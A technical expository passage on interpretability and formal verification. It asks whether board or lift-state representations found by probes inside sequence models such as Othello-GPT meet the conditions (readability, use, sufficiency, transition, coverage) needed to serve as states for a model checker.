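# World-state representations inside trained sequence models as states for a checkable model

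## Background: sequence models, probes and model checking

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item of a sequence from the items before it. The items may be words, moves in a board game or the turns a taxi takes. Although these networks are trained only on sequences, they often develop a readable record of the situation behind them, such as the pieces on the board or the taxi's location on the map. Researchers call this record a world-state representation. It interests people who study the internals of trained networks because the true situation in a game or on a map is known at every step, so they can check a reading of the network against it. It may also be useful in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of machines and programs, because such proofs need a state to work on and a record of the board is much like one.

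### Predicting the next item

A sequence consists of tokens, which come from a fixed list. The prefix is the part of the sequence that the model has received so far. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a sequence model as a function $m$ that takes a prefix $s$ and gives each token $a$ a probability $m(a \mid s)$. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The network has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the move that actually came next more probable. The network receives neither the rules nor a picture of the board. To generate a whole game, one repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the prefix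 and runs the network again.

Trained networks give nearly every token, legal or not, at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a continuation as allowed by the model only if the probability of each token in it is above a small threshold. Any claim that a model "never" makes an illegal move depends on such a convention.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the Othello network) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, of which the Othello network has eight. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position by itself. Both add their result to the vector already there, so that for the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ one layer amounts to

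$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{Attention}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i).$$

A transformer carries a vector at each position and adds to it at each layer. This vector is called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as the channel through which the parts of the network communicate, and according to *Undercurrent* (2026) it has become the standard place to look for stored information. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into scores for the next token. The numbers computed inside the network during a run are called its activations.

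Attention at position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. A lift controller stores where the lift is but not how it got there. At each step, a transformer can use vectors for every earlier move, and its design does not require it to compress the past into one compact state before it predicts. If a board is found in its residual stream, the network may have computed that board afresh from the move list instead of updating the previous one.

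### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact off a network's internal activations. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations together with the true answer (say, whether a given square is black, white or empty), trains the probe on some of these pairs and measures its errors on the rest. For an activation vector $x$, the linear probe of Li and colleagues is

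$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights that turns the 512 numbers into three scores and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Their two-layer probe is

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can only weigh and add, so it succeeds when the fact lies along fixed directions in the activations. The second layer lets the probe combine features, for instance to detect one only where another is absent.

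That extra power makes a probe's success harder to interpret. In Othello the list of moves fully determines the board, so a probe with enough capacity could compute the board from a bare record of the moves, and its success would then reflect its own computation. Researchers therefore compare the trained network with a randomly initialised one, which has the same architecture but untrained weights. Always guessing "empty" mislabels 47% of Othello squares, but linear probes on Li and colleagues' untrained network mislabelled only 27 to 29%, since random weights still preserve some information about which moves occurred. Beating 47% therefore means very little, and a probe on a trained network has to beat the 27 to 29% error rate.

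*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "responses" in a dead fish, shows how much difference the baseline can make. In one test, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a widely used language model, far better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 random reinitialisations of the same model. In a second test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. A linear probe on the raw token vectors, before any layer had acted on them, explained about 45% of the variance, and after the vectors had passed through random layers, a probe still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did significantly better, so the network had learned something about space, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

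Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with randomised labels that it can solve only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear probes low selectivity. Linear probes are still not always the right choice. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a fact is absent, because the fact may be present in a form that no linear readout can recover.

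Even a selective probe with a good baseline doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. The researcher trains the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy establishes only a correlation between activations and board. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that didn't help the network with its own task.

### Changing activations and comparing outputs

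Interventions, which deliberately change internal activations to see how the output changes, address that gap. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activation at one layer and position from the first run, then repeats the second run with that activation pasted in at the same layer. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the pasted activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. For a network trained on a game, the experimenter can instead adjust the activations until a probe classifies a black square as white, then compare the network's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

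The edit may put the network in a condition that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a toy case. Suppose all natural activations lie within a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$, both natural points, gives the patched point $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. They found the same kind of drift in three common intervention methods on real networks. Often the drift does no harm, because later layers ignore the unnatural part. Sometimes it activates a normally inactive pathway, and the network produces the expected answer for the wrong reason.

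In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily an edit can succeed through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They planted pathways in language models that stay silent on every ordinary test prompt, then had an optimiser search for the most effective direction to edit. The task was to choose between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways were of the kinds that drive single units outside their normal range, they produced most of the effect in 81 to 100% of successful edits. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed any such reliance on abnormal activity, although the check can miss pathways whose single units all stay within range. But in an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% of the successes from one restricted search on subject–verb agreement were suspect. A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the record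 can drive the output, but it doesn't establish that the network normally works that way, especially if the experimenter has optimised the edit heavily.

### A lift as a finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton gives a precise notion of state. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of moves $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set of accepting states $F$ and a transition function $\delta$, which gives the next state from the current state and the next move.

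For example, a lift serving three floors can be at floor 1, 2 or 3 or in one of the two gaps between them, with its door open or closed, which makes ten states. The start state is floor 1 with the door closed. The four moves are *up* and *down*, which shift the lift by half a floor, and *open* and *close*, which work the door. Under the design, *up* and *down* are legal only with the door closed and only within the shaft, *open* only at a floor, and *close* only when the door is open. So $\delta$(floor 1 closed, *up*) = gap 1–2 closed. An illegal move leads to an extra reject state with no way out, and every other state is accepting.

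A log of this lift is a sequence such as *up, up, open, close, down*, and one could train a sequence model on many such logs without mentioning floors or doors. Vafa and colleagues treat Othello and routes through Manhattan the same way. A sequence is legal exactly when the automaton never enters the reject state while reading its moves in order.

### What a model checker does

Model checking is an exhaustive, automatic test of whether every run of a formal model satisfies a stated property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, published the idea independently at the start of the 1980s. The checker takes in a model and a property. For the lift the property might be that the door is never open between floors, which in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, reads

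$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{open} \wedge \text{between floors}),$$

with $\mathbf{G}$ for "always". The basic algorithm, as Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, presents it, keeps a set of states already visited and a list of states still to explore. It takes a state from the list, tests the property there, and adds every successor that it has not yet seen. Applied to the lift, with the nearest states first, it finds:

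| Moves from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | floor 1 closed |
| 1 | gap 1–2 closed; floor 1 open |
| 2 | floor 2 closed |
| 3 | gap 2–3 closed; floor 2 open |
| 4 | floor 3 closed |
| 5 | floor 3 open |
| 6 | none |

The search stops after visiting eight states. None of them has the door open in a gap, which proves that the property holds for every run of the lift, however long.

If the designer forgot to require a closed door for *up* and *down*, the checker would find that "floor 1 open" has a new successor, "gap 1–2 open", which violates the property. It would return the run that led there, *open, up*. An engineer can see from such a counterexample what to fix, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) say in *Model Checking* that some people use model checkers for this feature alone.

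Properties can also require that something eventually happens. "The lift eventually reaches floor 3" fails even for the correct design, and the counterexample is an endless loop of *up, down, up, down*. For sequence models, the most important property is that the model never produces an illegal continuation of a legal prefix. This is the simpler kind of property, which requires only that nothing bad happens.

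### Why activations resist enumeration

The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states. Merz describes a more realistic lift model that also tracks the calls waiting at each floor. It has 6,151 states for four floors, 35,721 for five and 194,556 for six. Searching state by state becomes hard somewhere beyond one to ten million states. Clarke and colleagues report that symbolic methods, which store sets of states as compact formulas, have handled more than $10^{120}$ states on some systems by exploiting regularities in circuits and protocols.

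A transformer's activations are much harder to enumerate. The Othello network produces eight vectors of 512 numbers for each move, which makes 122,880 numbers after 30 moves. Even if we keep only the sign of each number in a single vector, there are $2^{512}$ combinations, about $10^{154}$. Most of these never occur, but nobody has a list of those that do.

The search would also be far too large to finish, because internal states would almost never recur. With the lift, *up, down* leads back to a state already in the visited set, so the checker need not explore it again. A transformer adds a new column of vectors with each move, and two different move sequences that reach the same Othello board generally produce different vectors. The checker would therefore have to explore the tree of all possible games.

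Engineers handle such explosions by merging many detailed states into one and checking the smaller, abstract model. For the lift, the abstract model can omit the floor number and keep only whether the lift is at a floor and whether the door is open. This leaves three reachable states, on which the door property can still be proved. If every step of the real system has a counterpart in the abstract model, any property proved of all abstract runs also holds for the real system. However, a property of the real system can fail in the abstract model. For example, the real lift never makes more than four *up* moves in a row, but the abstract lift can go up forever. A counterexample found in an abstract model may therefore not occur in the real system, so someone has to replay it there to check.

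A board read from inside a network can serve as the abstract state for model checking only if it determines which moves the network allows, whatever sequence of moves led to it. An accurate probe does not establish this. If the condition holds, a checker could start from the opening board, follow every move the network allows, update the board by the rules of Othello, and search for a board on which the network allows an illegal move. The search would be huge but finite, since 64 squares with three possible contents each allow at most $3^{64}$ boards, about $3 \times 10^{30}$. Different move sequences can also lead to the same board.

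## What a representation must do to serve as a state

A probe that reads the lift's position correctly on a test set establishes only one of the facts that a model checker relies on. A record inside a network must meet five conditions to serve as the state of a formal model, and it can meet some without meeting others.

Some notation makes the conditions exact. Let $h(s)$ be the activations that the network computes from a prefix $s$, and $q(s)$ the true state that $s$ leads to. A decoder $g$ turns activations into a record $r$. The record may describe the whole state or only part of it, such as the door, and $\rho(q)$ is the part of $q$ that it should describe. Let $h(s)[r]$ and $q(s)[r]$ be the activations and the true state after someone replaces the old record with $r$. The set $A(h)$ contains the next moves that the network allows from activations $h$, and $L^m(s)$ contains the continuations,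 of any length, that it allows after $s$.

### Five conditions

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | $g(h(s)) = \rho(q(s))$ | The decoder returns the true value. |
| Use | $A(h(s)[r]) = \mathrm{Legal}(q(s)[r])$ | Editing the record changes the allowed moves as the rules say. |
| Sufficiency | $g(h(s)) = g(h(s')) \Rightarrow L^m(s) = L^m(s')$ | Prefixes with the same record have the same allowed continuations. |
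| Transition | $g(h(sa)) = T(g(h(s)), a)$ | The present record and the move $a$ determine the next record. |
| Coverage | All of the above for every $s \in D$ | $D$ contains every prefix that the proof covers, not a sample. |

Suppose a network trained on lift logs keeps an exact record of the lift's position and door state in one block of its activations, but computes its predictions from another block that holds only the raw list of moves. The record can be decoded, but editing it doesn't change the predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe this split in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and warn that it could easily arise in practice. With enough dimensions, even a linear decoder can probably find some simple fact about the world that the rest of the network ignores.

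A record can be readable and used by the network without being sufficient. Suppose a decoder reads only whether the lift door is open or closed. Changing the record from "closed" to "open" while the lift is at floor 2 leaves *close* as the only allowed move, as it should. The record also has a transition function, since *open* opens the door, *close* closes it and the other two moves leave it alone. But the record does not determine which moves are allowed, because the door is closed both at the start and after *up, up, up, up*, and a network that has learned the rules allows *up* only in the first case.

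If the decoder reports only whether the lift is at floor 1, its answer can be right every time and still have no transition function. When the answer is "no" and the next move is *down*, the new answer is "yes" if the lift was in the gap above floor 1 and "no" if it was at floor 2. A record of the whole state that is correct on every legal prefix always has a transition function, because it matches the true state, which has one. For a whole-state record, the transition condition therefore adds something only where the readings contain errors.

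Experiments leave the coverage condition unsettled. A network might track the lift perfectly on logs of up to 500 moves, the longest in its training data, and make errors on longer ones. A test set of logs within that range would show no errors. Small error rates also add up over long runs. If a record goes wrong independently on one move in a thousand, only about 37% of runs of 1,000 moves are free of errors. A lower standard may be enough for other purposes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats a network's understanding as a matter of degree, and requires an internal model that compresses real regularities and predicts materially better than chance. That standard is too low for a proof about every run.

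### A definition of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wrote their definition because researchers were arguing about world models without agreeing on what the words meant. In their scheme a world $W$ produces data $X$ through an observation function $\alpha$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations $Z$, and the second part, $f_2$, turns the activations into an output $Y$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if decoding them gives the same result as simplifying the world directly. With $g$ for the decoder, which turns $Z$ into $M$, and $\varphi_1$ for the simplification, which turns $W$ into $M$, every state $w$ of the world must satisfy

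$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w).$$

For the lift, $W$ is the lift itself, $\alpha$ produces the log of moves, and $M$ could be the position and door. The equation then expresses readability. Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for $g$. Without this restriction, $g$ could be any function and the definition would exclude nothing.

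They add further terms to rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads it directly from the input. The lift's position fails this test because its height in half-floors is the number of *up* moves minus the number of *down* moves, which a linear function of the log can compute. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output. The lift's position passes this test if the output shows only which moves are allowed, because both gaps allow *up* and *down*. Neither property matters much for verification, since a record can serve equally well as a state whether it was easy or hard to compute.

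The causal terms that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define matter more. A world model is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if there is a function $\varphi_2$ with $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$, so that the record determines the whole output. Causal completeness guarantees that the record is sufficient for the next move, but not for later moves, because they leave the effects of actions to future work. They also accept equations that hold to a good approximation, which is reasonable for describing real networks. A network can therefore contain a world model in their sense and still lack a transition function or fail on rare prefixes.

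### When two prefixes lead to the same state

Sufficiency depends on which prefixes should count as equivalent, and a classic result about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, settles this. Call two prefixes equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both:

$$s \sim s' \iff \text{for every } x:\ (sx \text{ is legal} \Leftrightarrow s'x \text{ is legal}).$$

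By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the legal sequences if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. A state is thus exactly the information about the past that can still affect what is legal. In the lift, the prefixes *up* and *up, up, down* are equivalent because both lead to the gap between floors 1 and 2.

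Telling two states apart may take more than one move. The two gaps allow the same next moves, *up* and *down*, but *up, up* is legal only from the lower gap. From the upper one, it would take the lift through the roof. A test of only the next move therefore cannot detect a network that has confused the gaps.

Vafa and colleagues prove that next-move tests would be enough if a network passed them perfectly. A network that allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal prefix also allows exactly the legal continuations of every length, because a continuation is legal when each of its moves is legal at its turn. They use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that this result doesn't hold when the network is right after nearly every prefix but not all of them.

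Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for $n$ discs, until the board is full. Nobody wins. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of discs in each column. Consider a predictor that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It allows an illegal move only when some column is full. With $n = 1{,}000$, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is

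$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

The predictor contains no information about the board, yet it is right in over 99% of states. The high score comes from the size of the board, since the same calculation gives 34% with six rows, as in the ordinary game.

### The compression and distinction tests

To catch such failures, Vafa and colleagues compare continuations at the point where they begin to distinguish two states. For states $q_1$ and $q_2$, the Myhill–Nerode interior is the set of continuations legal from both. The boundary $B^W(q_1,q_2)$ is the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and that become legal from both when the last move is removed. For the lower and upper gaps of the lift, *up* is in the interior and *up, up* is on the boundary. The interior can be enormous. In one of their examples, a pair of cumulative Connect-4 boards, the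 shortest boundary continuation has four moves, yet the interior contains about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ continuations of 29 moves.

A network has a boundary of its own. For prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$, let $B^m(s_1,s_2)$ be the set of shortest continuations that the network allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Write $\Delta^m$ for all the continuations, short or long, that the network allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and $\Delta^W$ for all those that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. Two scores then compare the boundaries:

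$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap \Delta^m|}{|B^W|},$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap \Delta^W|}{|B^m|}.$$

Recall is the share of the true differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same true state and checks whether the network gives them the same continuations. Because the state is the same, precision is 1 if the network's boundary between the prefixes is empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction test takes prefixes that lead to different states and uses recall and precision to measure whether the network distinguishes them by the right continuations.

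Both tests are needed. A predictor that allows every continuation after every prefix never treats equivalent prefixes differently, so it passes the compression test perfectly, but its recall on the distinction test is 0. A network that behaved differently after every prefix could capture every true difference and still fail the compression test.

Neither test needs a decoder, because both compare the network's outputs with the true automaton. The compression test in effect checks sufficiency using the true state instead of the decoded one. Vafa and colleagues ran the tests on transformers trained on taxi routes and Othello games and found failures that next-move accuracy had not revealed. A single failed pair refutes sufficiency for the true state, but a perfect score on sampled pairs does not establish coverage. Arguing about prefixes that nobody has sampled requires knowing something about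 how the network produces its outputs.

### Causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a match between a network and a simpler causal model under which interventions on one agree with interventions on the other. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it with two translations. The map $\tau$ turns the values inside the network into values of the simpler model, and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The match is exact if both routes through this diagram give the same result for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers:

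$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
\text{intervention } I & \xrightarrow{\ \ \omega\ \ } & \text{intervention } \omega(I) \\
\downarrow & & \downarrow \\
\text{values in the network} & \xrightarrow{\ \ \tau\ \ } & \text{values in the model}
\end{array}
$$

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. As an equation, with $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the model and $\mathrm{Solve}$ for the values that result from a run,

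$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{N}_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}).$$

After the lift network processes *up, up*, the lift is at floor 2. One way to find which moves would be legal with the door open is to write "open" into the network's door record, run the rest of the network and translate the result. The other is to open the door in the automaton and look up the legal moves. If both give only *close*, the diagram commutes for this edit.

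*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not specify where in the network each variable sits. Constructive abstraction does specify this, by giving each variable of the simpler model its own set of network variables, with no overlap between sets. Individual neurons can rarely be divided this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained to compare two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether that pair matches. Researchers could not assign these two variables to separate groups of neurons, but they found the variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

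The usual experiment is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. Suppose the first pair in the base input matches and the second does not, so the right answer is "no". Replacing the variable for the second pair with its value from a source input in which that pair matches should change the answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

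This accuracy is an average, so it measures an approximate match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a distance between the two results in the diagram, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the distances. The statistic is often the mean, but other researchers have proposed the maximum. The choice matters a great deal for verification. If one edit in a thousand makes the network disagree with the algorithm, and a disagreement counts as distance 1, the mean distance is 0.001 and the maximum is 1. The match is exact only if the maximum is zero over all the interventions in question.

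### Simulation relations

Causal abstraction compares runs under interventions. A model checker needs to know that the abstract model can follow every step of the real system, and the standard tool for this is a simulation relation. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the definition. The relation $R$ pairs states of the real system with states of the abstract model so that:

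1. every start state of the real system has a partner among the abstract start states;
2. paired states agree on the facts that the property mentions;
3. if $x$ and $r$ are partners and the real system can step from $x$ to $x'$, then the abstract model can step from $r$ to some $r'$ that is a partner of $x'$.

Under these conditions, every real run has a matching abstract run with the same relevant facts at each step, so proofs about the abstract model also apply to the real runs.

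The real states may be vectors of numbers and the pairing may come from a trained network. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) pairs each state of a physical system with the region into which a learned encoder places it. For a sequence model, the natural pairing is between activations $h(s)$ and the decoded record $g(h(s))$. The step condition then becomes

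$$g(h(sa)) \in T(g(h(s)), a) \quad \text{for every } s \in D \text{ and every move } a \text{ allowed after } s,$$

where $T$ may now offer several next records. The question of whether the lift is at floor 1 had no transition function, because *down* could turn a "no" into either answer. A relation that permits both answers is sound.

The same device can repair a lack of sufficiency, by attaching to each record every move that the network allows after any prefix with that record. For the door-only record, "closed" would then come with *up*, *down* and *open*. The checker would then raise false alarms, such as reporting that the lift might leave floor 3 upwards, which a correct network never allows. These false alarms do not occur where the record has exact transitions and is sufficient. *An efficient simulation algorithm based on abstract interpretation* (2007) describes the two-way case,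 in which a property of the same kind holds in the abstract model if and only if it holds in the original.

Coverage is the only condition that cannot be relaxed. An abstract model that allows steps the network never takes can still support a proof, but one that omits even 0.1% of the network's steps cannot, because the omitted steps may be the illegal ones.

The definition of a simulation does not require the network to use a record. It covers only activations that real prefixes produce, and an edit may produce activations that no real prefix does. Edits still help in finding the proof. If the network does not use a record, the record may agree with the outputs on every tested prefix, but nothing in the network connects the two, so there is no reason to expect agreement on untested prefixes. If editing the record changes the outputs as expected, that suggests where such a connection might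 lie.

### Why the decoder must be limited

The five conditions place no limit on the decoder $g$, so $g$ could compute the state itself rather than read off one the model had computed, as a powerful enough probe can. If every lift log produced different activations, a huge lookup table could map each log's activations to the correct state.

Interventions may not show which algorithm a network uses if the translation between network and algorithm can be any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such translations and under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, at least for interventions built from values that real inputs produce. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer maps two inputs to the same activations, that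 every layer has some activations that produce each possible output, that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's structure, and that the network solves the task. The first four are plausible for many transformers.

Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs, the accuracy of linear translations fell sharply in the trained network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network's variables are stored. The fall disappeared when a second neural network served as the translation, but this more powerful translation also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. In another task, a language model reads that two people are together and that one gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The translation reached near-perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models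 of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters, so it had evidently learned to do the task itself.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that implementation is always relative to a class of permitted translations. They accept that even a contorted translation gives control over the network, and that it is hard to ask for more when explaining one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, and for that the translation has to follow how the network encodes information. The results of Sutter, Minder and colleagues support this reply. A translation they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another.

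The fifth assumption weakens this objection in verification. A verifier wants to prove that the network solves the task on every input, so the proof cannot rely on a translation that exists only if the network already does so. Keeping the decoder simple also makes the proof easier, because showing that the step condition holds on unseen prefixes requires reasoning about the decoder as well as the network.

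Linear decoders are the usual choice, but they do not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One separates inputs by some fact, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. A linear translation can join the two so that replacing the fact appears to cause the change in output. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, this method made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

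The same thing happened with a more plausible variable. In two-digit addition, a natural algorithm carries a one when the units add up to more than 9. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B in which edits to the supposed carry changed the tens digit as expected under this algorithm. Removing the subspace lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model did not depend on the variable the edits seemed to reveal, but it is not conclusive, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the loss.

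## Othello: finding the board inside the network and editing it

Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A move places a disc on an empty square. It is legal if, in at least one of the eight directions from that square, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs leads to a disc of the player's colour. Every disc enclosed in this way changes colour. A player without a legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

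A network that receives only the list of moves can easily work out which squares are empty, because a square outside the centre stays empty until it appears in the list. Colours are harder to work out, because a disc may turn over many times and a move on one side of the board can turn discs on the other. The list also doesn't mark passes. After a pass the same colour moves twice in a row, which the network can detect only by tracking the board.

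### Training with one opening missing

Li and colleagues trained their eight-layer transformer on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. On games outside the training set, the network's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training.

The network might have achieved this by memorising games. To check, another network was trained on 20 million new games, none of which opened with C5. Black has only four possible first moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network's most probable move was illegal in only 0.02% of test positions, although it had never received the test sequences. Memorised sequences therefore can't explain the result, but the network may still have been familiar with some of the boards, because games with different openings can reach the same position.

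### Probing for black and white

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer but about 26% on the untrained network, so their extra capacity was not enough to compute the board from the moves alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

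*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a different baseline for the linear result by measuring how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. The predictor received facts such as who placed a disc on a square and how long ago, but not which discs had since flipped. It was right on about 80% of squares. A linear colour probe on Li and colleagues' network was right on only 74.5%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

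### Mine, yours and empty

The network did encode the board linearly, but in terms other than black and white. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes finding this code while looking at single neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the reverse colours when the other was. This makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

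A linear colour probe cannot read such a code. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $+1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$k = m \cdot p.$$

The disc is black when $m$ and $p$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$, and no weighted sum of the two can separate these cases from the other two. A probe with a second layer can separate them by computing the product of $m$ and $p$. Nanda suggests that Li and colleagues' two-layer probes did this, which would explain why they succeeded where linear probes failed.

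Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". These probes reached 99.6% accuracy per square. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own network of the same size and obtained 99.5%. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe misclassified.

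| Layer | Colour, linear (Li and colleagues) | Colour, two-layer (Li and colleagues) | Mine or yours, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The new labels also pass Garg's test, because a linear probe for them was right on 98.6% of squares, while the best prediction without flips was right on about 81%. Both teams also found attention heads consistent with these labels. At each step, these heads draw only on the moves of one player, either the one about to move or the opponent.

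Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are the obvious labels for a person looking at the board, but a verifier who used them with a linear decoder would have concluded that the network had no usable state.

The relative labels are also the better choice for a formal model. Legal moves in Othello depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move, so a board $r$ in these labels settles what is legal. It has a transition function as well. Write $\mathrm{play}(r,a)$ for the board after the player has placed a disc on square $a$ and turned over the enclosed discs, and $\mathrm{swap}$ for exchanging "mine" and "yours". Then

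$$T(r,a) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{swap}(\mathrm{play}(r,a)) & \text{if the opponent can reply,}\\ \mathrm{play}(r,a) & \text{if the opponent must pass.}\end{cases}$$

A board state that records discs as black or white also needs an entry for whose turn it is. The number of discs determines this only until a player passes.

Passes also complicate the relative labels. Nanda and colleagues treated black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" on even ones, which gives the wrong labels after a pass. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, avoided this problem by replaying every game to find out whose turn it was.

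They also tested part of the transition function, namely whether the record changes when a move flips a disc. They collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flipped exactly one disc, and paired each move with another legal move from the same position that did not flip it. The probe's reading of who owned the disc differed between the two moves by an average of about 14 on a log-odds scale, a factor of about a million in the odds.

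The decoder can be simpler than 64 separate probes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, whereas separate probes treat "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" as unrelated facts. A tensor product probe gives each square one vector and each label another, and combines them through a map that all squares share. Cao and colleagues fitted one with 56,582 parameters and 99.2% accuracy, compared with 98,304 parameters and 99.4% accuracy for the separate probes. The smaller decoder may be worth the lost accuracy in a proof.

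### Two ways to edit the board

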